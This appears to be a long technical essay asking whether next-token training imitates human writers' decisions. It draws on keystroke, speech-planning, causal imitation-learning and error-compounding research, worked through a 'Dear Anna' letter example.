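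The length of a burst depends on how easily the writer finds words and how easily they can type or handwrite them. Chenoweth and Hayes (2001) found that undergraduates produced longer bursts in their first language than in their second, and that among second-language writers the more skilled ones produced longer bursts. Olive and Cislaru describe an experiment in which some participants typed on a scrambled keyboard or wrote in an unfamiliar capital script. Their bursts were about six words shorter than those of people who typed or wrote normally. A burst can't simply be the unit in which people decide, because there is no reason to think the scrambled keyboard changed how much they decided at once.

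Writers may also keep making decisions during a stretch without pauses. Adults with practiced handwriting can plan and revise while the pen is moving. Dux Speltz and colleagues explain that competent typists usually leave 150 to 170 milliseconds between keys, and that a longer gap appears when they haven't finished planning the next words in time. Planning that is finished in time leaves no such gap in the keystroke log.

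Pauses suggest that writers make decisions of several sizes. Vasylets and Marín report that pauses are longest between paragraphs, shorter between sentences, shorter still between smaller units, and shortest inside words. We would expect this pattern if people decide on a paragraph, then a sentence, then a phrase. But writers may also be rereading or resting at these points, and the nine studies in the review were too few and too varied for firm conclusions about how bursts and pauses correspond to units of language.

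### How far ahead speakers plan

Speech should suit the token-level reading better than writing does, since a speaker can't delete a word. Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), the standard account of speech production, divides the process into three stages. In the first, the speaker prepares a message that isn't yet in words. In the second, the speaker finds the words and grammar, and then the sounds. In the third, the speaker moves the mouth to pronounce them. The stages overlap, so a speaker can be pronouncing the start of a sentence while still finding words for its end.

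Experiments have measured how far ahead speakers plan. In a 1996 study by Antje Meyer, Dutch speakers described pairs of pictures with sentences such as "the arrow is next to the bag" while hearing a distracting word. A distractor related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence. A distractor that sounded like the first noun sped it up, but one that sounded like the second did not. Speakers had probably chosen both nouns before they began speaking, but had prepared the sound of only the first. Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked the eyes of people describing simple scenes and found that they looked at each thing a little less than a second before naming it.

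How far ahead people plan what they say varies. Ferreira and Swets (2002) asked people to say the answers to sums in full sentences. Without time pressure, people took longer to begin when the sum was harder, which suggests they finished the calculation first. With a deadline, they did part of the calculation while speaking. These studies all used short sentences about pictures or numbers, so we can learn little from them about how someone composes a long argument. In such sentences, speakers commit to more than the next word but not to everything they are going to say, and they adjust the amount to the circumstances.

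### Deleting and moving text

The most detailed record of long writing is *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which logged the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students over four months as they wrote five research papers. The dataset has 61,504 writing actions, each labeled by purpose. Producing text accounts for 57.4% of them, revision for 25.4% and planning for 9.7%. The students added 118,960 words and deleted 62,679, more than half as many, though a passage that someone moved may count in both totals. In 57% of sittings, the writer switched among at least three purposes, such as drafting a sentence, inserting a figure and making an earlier claim clearer.

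These figures probably understate planning, because the software recorded only what happened in the online editor and missed any notes on paper or in other programs. Research papers are also an extreme case. Dux Speltz and colleagues cite earlier work in which students writing essays in less than half an hour spent about 13% of their time looking back at their text and mostly corrected single words. A two-line email may involve no revision.

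Suppose someone writing to a customer types "Hey Anna", decides that this is too casual, moves the cursor back and replaces "Hey" with "Dear". The finished text is "Dear Anna", the same as if the writer had typed it straight through. The token-level formulation allows only the straight-through history. One can extend it to allow revision by making the state the document plus the cursor position and adding actions to move and delete. It remains a Markov decision process, but each text then has many possible histories, and its probability is no longer the product of its token probabilities. The sequence-level formulation is compatible with both histories because it doesn't describe how the response was produced, which makes it hard to refute as a description of writing but also uninformative.

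Le and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the purpose of a writer's next edit, out of 15 possibilities, from the text before it. GPT-5, without any training on the task, scored 0.41 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts common labels more heavily. Answering "text production" every time would score about 0.42, if the test examples had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. Two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, reached 0.64 after training on the data, so the earlier text carries some information about what comes next. The remaining errors don't prove that the writers had hidden goals, because several next moves can be reasonable at the same point and a better model might make fewer errors.

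### Tokens are not the writer's units

Even a writer who worked strictly from left to right wouldn't be choosing tokens. A language model's vocabulary usually comes from a procedure such as byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to translation in 2016. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare words are split into several. A token-level description could therefore attribute a different number of choices to the writer of the same email, depending on which model's vocabulary it used.

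Frequency isn't a good guide to how people divide up their writing. Olive and Cislaru compared the bursts in which social workers wrote reports on children at risk (six reports, 13,701 words) with the strings of words that recurred in the texts. Few bursts matched a recurring string. Short and medium bursts were mostly complete grammatical units, while recurring strings of similar size often broke off in the middle of one. The recurring strings were at least two words long, so the comparison with tokens is indirect, but the results suggest that a string that recurs isn't necessarily a unit of thought.

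One text can also correspond to several token sequences. Suppose the vocabulary for the greetings also contained the pieces "An", "na" and "dy". After "Dear", a model might give "Anna" a probability of 0.5, "An" 0.1 and "Bob" 0.4, and after "An" it might give "na" 0.6 and "dy" 0.4. It can then spell "Dear Anna" in two ways, and the probability of the text is the sum over both:

$$P(\text{text} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{ that spells the text}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

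If "Dear" has probability 0.5, the text's total probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.28. Ordinary training uses only the split that the tokenizer produces, which has probability 0.25, so it computes a log-loss of 1.386 instead of the text's actual loss of 1.273. In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) trained translation models on several random splits of each sentence, which made them more robust.

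The ambiguity affects both formulations. In the token-level one, the same letter takes two or three actions, depending on how it is split into tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99, its reward is therefore worth 0.990 or 0.980 at the first token. In the sequence-level one, "the whole response" can mean a string of characters or a string of tokens. "Dear Anna" is one action under the first definition and two under the second, one for each split. In practice, a program that turns a sampled response into plain text and later splits it into tokens again may mistakenly update the model on a sequence that the model never produced.

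Readers and writers only care about the text, so the two versions of "Dear Anna" are the same to them. Some researchers train on phrases or longer segments instead of tokens, but a segment that a program picks out isn't necessarily a unit that a writer chose either.

### Emitting one token and deciding one token

People type a message one key at a time, but that doesn't mean they choose it one character at a time. Similarly, we can't tell how far ahead the computation behind each token reaches just because a language model outputs one token per step.

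A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes internal vectors at every token, and later positions can use the vectors from earlier ones. During training, errors on later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier positions, so a model can learn to calculate something at one word that only becomes useful ten words later. *Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested this by training models with that influence cut off, so that each position learned only from its own prediction. On an artificial task built to require preparation, the ordinary models clearly prepared for later tokens. On normal text, most of the computation that helped with later tokens seemed to be useful for the next token anyway, though preparation specifically for later tokens increased with model size.

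More direct evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found active internal patterns that represented "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the representation of the last word affected the words leading up to it.

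This result comes from one model on short poems, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) set out stricter criteria for planning and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model completed the same kind of poem without planning the rhyme. On programming tasks, it sometimes represented a later token early and sometimes didn't, even on similar problems. Larger and newer models may well plan more, but choosing a rhyme one line ahead takes far less planning than outlining an essay.

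Planning of this kind is compatible with the token-level formulation, which requires only that the prefix determine the next token's probabilities. The model computes its internal patterns from the prefix, so the same prefix always produces the same patterns, apart from small numerical differences between runs. If "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, chance can decide between them only through the tokens sampled afterward. A person can privately choose one of them before the text shows which. The token-level formulation therefore accurately describes a language model that plans, but not a person who does. This difference is also a problem for the idea that a model learns to imitate the writer's decisions.

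A plan can also become part of the prefix, and so part of the state, once it is written down. Hayes stopped treating planning as a separate process in his later model of writing, on the grounds that making a written plan is itself writing that helps the author write something else. Language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Does the mismatch matter?

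Evidence about how people write arguably doesn't count against either formulation, because both are tools for training models and needn't describe a mind. An engineer who models a robot arm as choosing a motor command every few milliseconds isn't making a claim about how people reach for a cup. Similarly, the token-level formulation treats a token as the "action" because the software samples one token at a time and the training algorithm needs that token's probability to compute an update.

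The ScholaWrite project offers some evidence that imitating the human writing process doesn't by itself produce better writing. Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on keystroke data from the writing of five papers. The trained and original models then each revised four abstracts of published papers over 100 steps, choosing a purpose at every step. The trained model alternated between drafting and revising more as people do, and it used 9.75 different purposes on average, compared with 6.75 for the original. But three human judges all rated the original higher on fluency, coherence and even similarity to human writing. The trained model's edits matched its stated purpose in only about 16 of 100 steps, compared with 38 for the original. A larger model trained on more papers might do better.

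The reply is weaker for the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from texts that people wrote. Many researchers describe that stage as imitation of an expert, the human author, and treat each token as one of the author's decisions, which is a claim about how people write.

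## Is next-token training an imitation of the writer's decisions?

Imitation learning trains a program from recordings of an expert, without a reward. Behavioral cloning, its simplest form, turns the recordings into pairs of a state and the action the expert took, and the program learns to predict the action from the state. To make a car steer itself, for example, one can record camera images together with the driver's steering, then fit a network that outputs a steering angle for each new image.

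Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token training as a special case, because minimizing the log-loss on recorded text is behavioral cloning in the token-level Markov decision process. The algebra is exact, but cloning also rests on four assumptions, which become different claims about a letter depending on the formulation:

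| Cloning assumes that | Token-level claim | Sequence-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| an expert with a policy exists | the writer has a probability for every next token after every prefix | the writer has a probability for every whole letter, given the assignment |
| the recorded state holds what the expert acted on | the writer used only the assignment and the text so far | the writer used only the assignment |
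| the recorded action is the one taken | the writer produced these tokens in this order | the writer sent this letter |
| the learner will act in similar states | the model will continue prefixes like those in the writers' texts | the model will receive assignments like the writers' |

### An expert policy always exists

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the "expert" to be any policy, good or bad. They require only that the recordings come from running that policy and, for most of their analysis, that some model in the class being trained can match it.

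A policy that could have produced the recordings exists for any collection of texts. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability of text $y$ given the prompt $x$, however people came to write it, and let $P(y_{1:t} \mid x)$ be the total probability of all texts that begin with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_t$. Then define

$$\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_{1:t} \mid x)}{P(y_{1:t-1} \mid x)}$$

When we multiply these fractions along a text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving $P(y \mid x)$. So sampling token by token from $\pi_E$ reproduces the original distribution over texts exactly. The formula is undefined (0/0) at prefixes that nobody ever writes, and the data don't determine what comes next there.

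The writer need not have used this policy. Suppose the prompt asks for the opening of a letter to a customer without naming one. The writer first picks the recipient, Anna with probability 0.6 or Bob with 0.4, and then the greeting, "Dear" or "Hey". The probability of "Dear" is 0.9 for Anna but only 0.2 for Bob, an old friend. The cloned policy has to choose the greeting first, because it is the first token. It writes "Dear" with probability 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. It then writes "Anna" with probability 0.54/0.62 = 0.871 after "Dear" and 0.06/0.38 = 0.158 after "Hey".

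| Greeting | Writer: name, then greeting | Clone: greeting, then name |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Anna | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.62 × 0.871 = 0.54 |
| Hey Anna | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.06 |
| Dear Bob | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.62 × 0.129 = 0.08 |
| Hey Bob | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.38 × 0.842 = 0.32 |

Nobody could tell the two apart from their letters. The numbers would be the same if the company had two employees, one who writes only to Anna and sends 60% of the letters, and one who writes only to Bob. Each employee always knows the recipient, but a clone of their combined output selects one only at its second word. The "expert" behind a collection of web pages is a similar blend of writers.

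The policy can exist and still be hard to compute. Someone who writes "the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" probably picked the two primes and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. The cloned policy has to produce "89" after seeing only "the prime factors of 8,633 are", so it has to factor the number, and no known method could do that in reasonable time for numbers of several hundred digits. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a commenter makes this point with the large integers used in cryptography. Yudkowsky explains there that he was answering the argument that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The factoring example supports him about the training task, since predicting a person's words can be harder than writing them, but it doesn't show how well any actual model does the task.

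Changing the order of the text can make the policy much easier to learn. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe that people usually know their goal before their exact phrasing. Their method copies a few tokens from later in a training text to an earlier point and puts them between special markers. In the letter example, the model would see "Anna" before "Dear Anna".

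They tested this on a path-finding puzzle in which several routes leave the start and only one reaches the goal, so the first step is the hard one. Ordinary next-token training reached accuracies of 0.50 with two routes, 0.20 with five and 0.05 with twenty, no better than guessing. With the rearranged data, the model solved all of these puzzles. On paths twice as long, its direct answers were still no better than guessing, but it reached 0.91 when it first wrote a later part of the path as a goal. Because the puzzles are artificial, these results show that token order matters for learning, but they don't show which order human writers use.

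### Information the writer had

The clone in the letter example doesn't know who the letter is for, though the writer did. Research on imitation learning treats this kind of missing information as a basic obstacle. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that popular methods assume the learner observes everything the expert used, and derive a graphical test for when imitation can succeed even if it doesn't. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the problem to several actions in a row. Its example is a driver who reacts to car horns, while the recordings contain only images.

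Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, find that when the expert has private information, the best an imitator can do is average the expert's behavior over the possible values of that information, weighted by their probability given the history. The clone does this. The writer's probability of "Anna" is 1 if the letter is for Anna and 0 if it is for Bob. After "Dear", the recipient is Anna in 87.1% of letters, so the clone's probability of "Anna" is 0.871.

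Unlike the writer, a trained model can't privately choose a recipient before writing the greeting, because the prefix alone determines its internal state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model later answers "seven" in one run and "three" in another, the difference arose when the software sampled the answer.

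Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to put the missing information back into the data in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They view web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages of mathematical web pages. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on the passages and thoughts together solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw passages and 19.4% for one trained on step-by-step paraphrases. The generated thoughts may not resemble what the writers had in mind, and some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. But the small model also improved over three rounds of training on thoughts it had written itself.

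### Conditioning and intervening

If a company template forces every letter to begin with "Hey", the writer picks the recipient as before, so 60% of the letters still go to Anna. The clone, given "Hey" as its first word, writes "Anna" only 16% of the time. In its training data, people chose "Hey" themselves, mostly because they were writing to Bob.

Causal inference has names for the two quantities. *Conditioning* on "Hey" means looking only at letters whose writers chose that word, and *intervening* means setting the word from outside. The notation for an intervention is $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. With $r$ for the recipient,

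$$P(\text{Anna} \mid \text{Hey}) = \sum_r P(\text{Anna} \mid r, \text{Hey})\, P(r \mid \text{Hey}) = 0.158$$

$$P(\text{Anna} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{Hey})) = \sum_r P(\text{Anna} \mid r, \text{Hey})\, P(r) = 0.6$$

The formulas differ only in the weights on the recipients. A greeting is evidence about the recipient if the writer chose it, but not if a template imposed it.

Training the clone on more letters wouldn't help. A second writer could pick the greeting first, choosing "Dear" with probability 0.62, and then pick the name with odds that depend on the greeting. This writer would produce the same distribution of letters as the first but, if forced to begin with "Hey", would name Anna 16% of the time. The two writers differ only in how they respond to interventions, which the letters don't contain. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) make this point more generally in *Shaking the foundations*,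 arguing that even a dataset of every possible interaction can't teach a learner the right response to its own actions if a hidden factor influenced the expert's actions.

They focus mainly on models that act on their own predictions. Their demonstration uses five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know the best machine samples its next play from the model's prediction, then adds that play to the history as if the expert had made it. In two of three runs, the imitator settled on a bad machine.

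An expert's play multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best one, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A play without a payout should multiply those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together they give a factor of 2, so the imitator becomes more confident in a machine that it picked at random and that paid nothing. When the researchers treated past plays as interventions, the factor of 6 disappeared, and all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine. Three runs per condition only illustrate the effect, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

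It doesn't follow that a language model should treat every word of its own as an intervention. If the clone wrote "Hey" 38% of the time and then named Anna with probability 0.6 regardless, "Hey Anna" would make up 22.8% of its letters instead of 6%. Ortega and colleagues note that one needs to know the causal structure to compute the effect of an intervention. For the letters, it depends on who chose the greeting and whether the recipient was already fixed:

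| Who chose "Hey" | Is there already a recipient? | Right probability for "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| the writer, to suit the recipient | yes | 0.16 |
| a template | yes | 0.60 |
| the model, in an invented sample letter | no, the next word settles it | 0.16 |
| the model, for a user who has someone in mind but hasn't said who | yes | 0.60 |

The last row assumes that users write to Anna as often as the original writers did. The clone uses 0.16 in all four rows, so in the last one it gives "Bob" a probability of 0.84 when the user means Bob only 40% of the time. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more familiar case. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then predicts the next tokens from a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who wrote such sentences in the training data usually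 knew who the author was, so the model continues as though its guess were established.

This matters less when the rest of the text is more informative. If the prompt names the recipient, "Hey" adds no information about who it is, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small whenever the observations largely reveal the hidden factor. Assistants now often work with long prompts and documents, which should reduce the difference, though a long prompt can still omit the relevant fact.

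### Correcting the clone with feedback

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who knows the hidden information. After each word the model writes, the expert shows what they would write next. For the letters, someone who knows the recipient would continue the model's "Hey" with "Anna" 60% of the time, and the model would learn that probability. This requires an expert at every step, which a file of finished letters can't provide.

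Douglas and colleagues instead repeatedly retrain a model on its own actions and their results. They prove that this removes the error in a simplified setting with a finite number of states and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. After the model's own "Hey", "Anna" is correct 60% of the time, whatever the old letters suggested. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may improve models partly in this way, but their experiments used small models on simple games.

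Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data only confirms its errors. The two claims are compatible because the text contains only the model's guess, and the outcome shows whether that guess was right.

The hidden fact can also be the skill of the person acting. In another of Douglas and colleagues' examples, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The developer trains a model on games whose players chose at random, then asks it for the moves of a player who won. A random player wins a quarter of the time after an initial diamond and half the time after an initial heart, so only a third of the winners began with a diamond. The model also begins with a diamond a third of the time, even though it would then always play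 two more and win. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of initial diamonds to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, approaching 1.

### Finished text and the action taken

*Process vs. Product*, an essay on the limits of language models, observes that next-word training shows a model only the finished text, not how the writer produced it. Le and colleagues found in keystroke logs that writers delete and replace much of what they type, so the token in the finished text is often not the one the writer first put there.

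The assumption holds much better at the sequence level, because the writer did send this letter. It can still fail if an editor changed the wording, autocorrect replaced a name, or the program that collected the web page cut off the end. Shao and colleagues model such disturbances as noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, and show that plain cloning can learn the noise along with the behavior. Their remedy separates the behavior from the noise by using older parts of the history, which the current noise hasn't affected. But it assumes that the noise adds to the expert's action, as fluctuating costs add to an airline's ticket price, and noise doesn't add to words in a comparable way.

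The sequence-level reading also holds regardless of whether the writer started with the name or the greeting. But it doesn't cover continuing a text that someone else began, because it has no state in which "Hey" is on the page and the name is missing. A developer could add the imposed "Hey" to the prompt, but that creates a new context, and the old letters contain no examples of what a writer does in it. The network will still give "Anna" the conditional probability, 0.16.

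The problem returns in conversations even at the sequence level, where each reply is one action. The next prompt contains the model's earlier replies, and the model may treat a guess it made two replies ago as information from someone who knew the answer.

### Similar states

A perfect clone that writes a letter from the beginning encounters the same prefixes as the writers did, including "Dear" 62% of the time. Problems arise when a user, a template or an error in the clone produces different prefixes.

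The best-known example from imitation learning comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the braking in the recordings very well but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the network has braked. A network trained on images without the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

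"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces, in standard control tasks, the effect that extra information can make an imitator behave worse. It does this by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, the network with this information predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. The paper also cites another group's driving experiment, in which networks that saw the car's past path scored better on prediction but drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often. A good fit to recorded actions therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior.

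A language model's input consists largely of earlier actions, the kind of information that de Haan and colleagues added to their imitators' inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method meant to keep imitators from relying on their previous action and simply repeating it. That method doesn't carry over to writing, because earlier words often are a real cause of the next one, and a model that ignored them couldn't finish a sentence.

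Later remedies rely on interventions or gaze recordings, which text collections lack. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying the system's starting state. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human expert was looking. The closest equivalent for writing would be eye-tracking data like that used by Dux Speltz and colleagues, which exists for a few dozen essays but not for web text.

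A model's users can also differ from the writers of its training data in ways that no prompt reveals. If nine out of ten users write to Bob, a clone that reproduces the old letters perfectly will name Anna far too often. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that such a change in a hidden factor can make expert recordings useless for imitation, although a learner with a reward can still reach the best policy. The problem affects both formulations, since neither the prefix nor the assignment shows the difference.

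### One token as a complete episode

Next-token training can also be described without any claim about writers. Under teacher forcing, the next prefix always comes from the recorded text, whatever token the model would have chosen, so each token can be treated as a separate one-step episode. "Dear Anna" becomes two problems, predicting "Dear" from the prompt and predicting "Anna" from the prompt plus "Dear".

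Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derive the reward that log-loss implies in this reading. Let $s$ be the prefix and $w$ the recorded next token. Writing the gradient of the recorded token's log-probability as an average over tokens $a$ drawn from the model gives

$$\nabla \log \pi(w \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, r(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big], \qquad r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } a = w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

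This is the REINFORCE gradient for an episode of one action. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 and the recorded word is "Dear", the reward is 2 for "Dear" and 0 for "Hey". At a probability of 0.01, the reward for "Dear" would be 100. The training program has to treat the reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, because the expected reward is $\pi(w \mid s) \times 1/\pi(w \mid s) = 1$ for every model.

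Averaged over many letters, the rewards balance at the cloned policy. In the record, "Dear" is followed by "Anna" 87.1% of the time and by "Bob" 12.9% of the time. If the model gives "Anna" a probability of $q$, the average push on its score for "Anna" is 0.871(1 − q) − 0.129q = 0.871 − q, which is zero at q = 0.871.

The comparison with a bandit is imperfect because a bandit learner observes only the reward for its own choice, whereas here the record determines the reward of every token in the vocabulary. The program therefore computes the average exactly instead of sampling, which makes next-token training much less noisy than reinforcement learning with the same formula.

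Wu and colleagues use this reading to design other rewards. They raise the reward for the recorded token to a power that depends on the model's current probability, which makes the model more or less sharply peaked. For a token with probability 0.5, the reward of 2 becomes 2.28 in the sharper setting and 1.63 in the flatter one. They trained models of up to 20 billion parameters and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. Models from the sharper setting reasoned better afterward, although one might expect a flatter distribution to leave more to explore. However, with a changed reward, the model's probabilities no longer have to match the frequencies in the data, so even unlimited text would not make it an exact clone of the writers.

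The one-step reading accurately describes the training computation without settling what the writer decided and when. It stops being accurate once the model generates text on its own, because each token it emits becomes part of the prefix for the next.

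## Do small errors multiply when a model imitates token by token?

When a trained model generates text, its prefixes also contain its own mistakes. A model that misspells a customer's name in the first line of a letter has to continue from that misspelling, and its training data may contain few letters like that. If it does worse there, the next prefix will be even less like the training data. Researchers call this *error amplification*, *compounding error* or *exposure bias*, and they disagree about how much it harms long texts.

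### Two arguments that length is the problem

The older argument comes from robot control. As Foster and colleagues recount, Ross and Bagnell worked it out in 2010 for behavioral cloning. Suppose a cloned driver earns one point for every step on the road and differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, where the recordings offer no guidance, and the clone earns nothing more. A first mistake at step $h$ then costs the remaining $H-h+1$ points, where $H$ is the horizon, so the expected loss is at most

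$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-h+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.1%, the possible loss is about 5 points over 100 steps and 20 points over 200 steps. Doubling the length quadruples the possible loss. Ross and Bagnell found a problem with only three states in which the loss actually grows this way.

When a text receives a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, a mistake does less damage because it can lower the score by at most 1. The same reasoning then gives a bound of $\epsilon H$, which grows in proportion to length.

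The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument about language models in 2023. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

for an answer of $n$ tokens. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token text has a 37% chance of being free of errors, and a 1,000-token text has a chance of about 0.004%. Halving the error rate only doubles the length that a model can manage at a given level of reliability. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

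### Does the error rate stay the same?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

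The formula doesn't require errors to be independent if an error is defined strictly. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ makes a correct answer impossible, given that one was still possible before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct answer is then exactly the product of the factors $1-e_t$. Recovery needs no separate treatment, because a mistake that the model can still correct doesn't count as an error. For example, if a solution says that 7 × 8 = 54, corrects this two lines later and ends with the right result, it contains no error in this sense, provided that only the result counts. LeCun's argument then depends only on the claim that $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive value however long the text gets.

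A language model can't remove a wrong token from the prefix, but it can often write something afterward that makes up for the error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse (2026)* still describes an early error as something the model can't roll back. Miranda suggests modeling recovery with two states, on track and off track. If the language model goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1, it is on track about 0.1/0.11 = 91% of the time, even in a very long text. If the return probability is only 0.01, the figure falls towards 50%. Miranda proposes fitting this two-state model and LeCun's model to the success rates of real systems but reports no results.

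Some tokens also matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and context largely settle. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, they estimate

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Suppose these are the key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never fail. A 1,000-token text then has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. At 10,000 tokens the chance falls to about 0.01%, because it still decays exponentially when key tokens are a constant share of the text. They avoid this by assuming that the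 number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, for instance because even a book involves a limited number of decisions. They call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on repetitive tasks with one right output at each step, accuracy fell faster with length than independent errors would predict. The paper fits a per-step error rate that grows exponentially with output length, by a factor between 1.003 and 1.10, where 1 would mean independent errors. If the factor applies to each added step, 1.003 raises the error rate by about a third over 100 steps, and 1.10 doubles it in about seven. These tasks are unlike most writing and leave little room for recovery, since a wrong step stays wrong.

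*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a mechanism that would produce such a pattern. It assumes that every earlier error left in the context adds a little to the chance of failure at the next step. If a step fails with probability $\bar q$ when the context contains no errors, and $c$ is the strength of this effect, the failure probability at step $t$ is about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $\bar q$ = 1% and $c$ = 0.05, it reaches 2.5% at step 20. The paper doesn't fit either number to data.

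Whether small errors multiply probably depends on the kind of text. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) describes a task by how much each pair of positions in the output depend on each other. He proves an upper limit on the accumulated error when tokens depend only on nearby tokens, and a lower limit when dependence stretches across the whole text, so in that case some accumulation is unavoidable. He assumes that later tokens never undo an error. He also counts code among the tasks with short-range dependence, which is debatable, since a function call can depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier.

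Majumdar also proves that a perfect checker that steps in from time to time can reduce the accumulated error. The reduction can be very large even under LeCun's own assumptions. With an error rate of 1% per token, a model would need about 23,000 attempts on average to write a flawless 1,000-token text. If a checker tests every 100 tokens and the model rewrites only the pieces that fail, each piece takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the model generates about 2,700 tokens in total. A proof assistant such as Lean, which Miranda mentions, can check mathematics in this way, but no comparable checker exists for a text such as a letter.

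Majority voting is weaker evidence against LeCun's argument. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, and they argue that this would be impossible if errors compounded uniformly. But if each attempt succeeds 37% of the time and the failures scatter over many different answers, the right answer still gets the most votes.

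### Learning the distribution of whole texts

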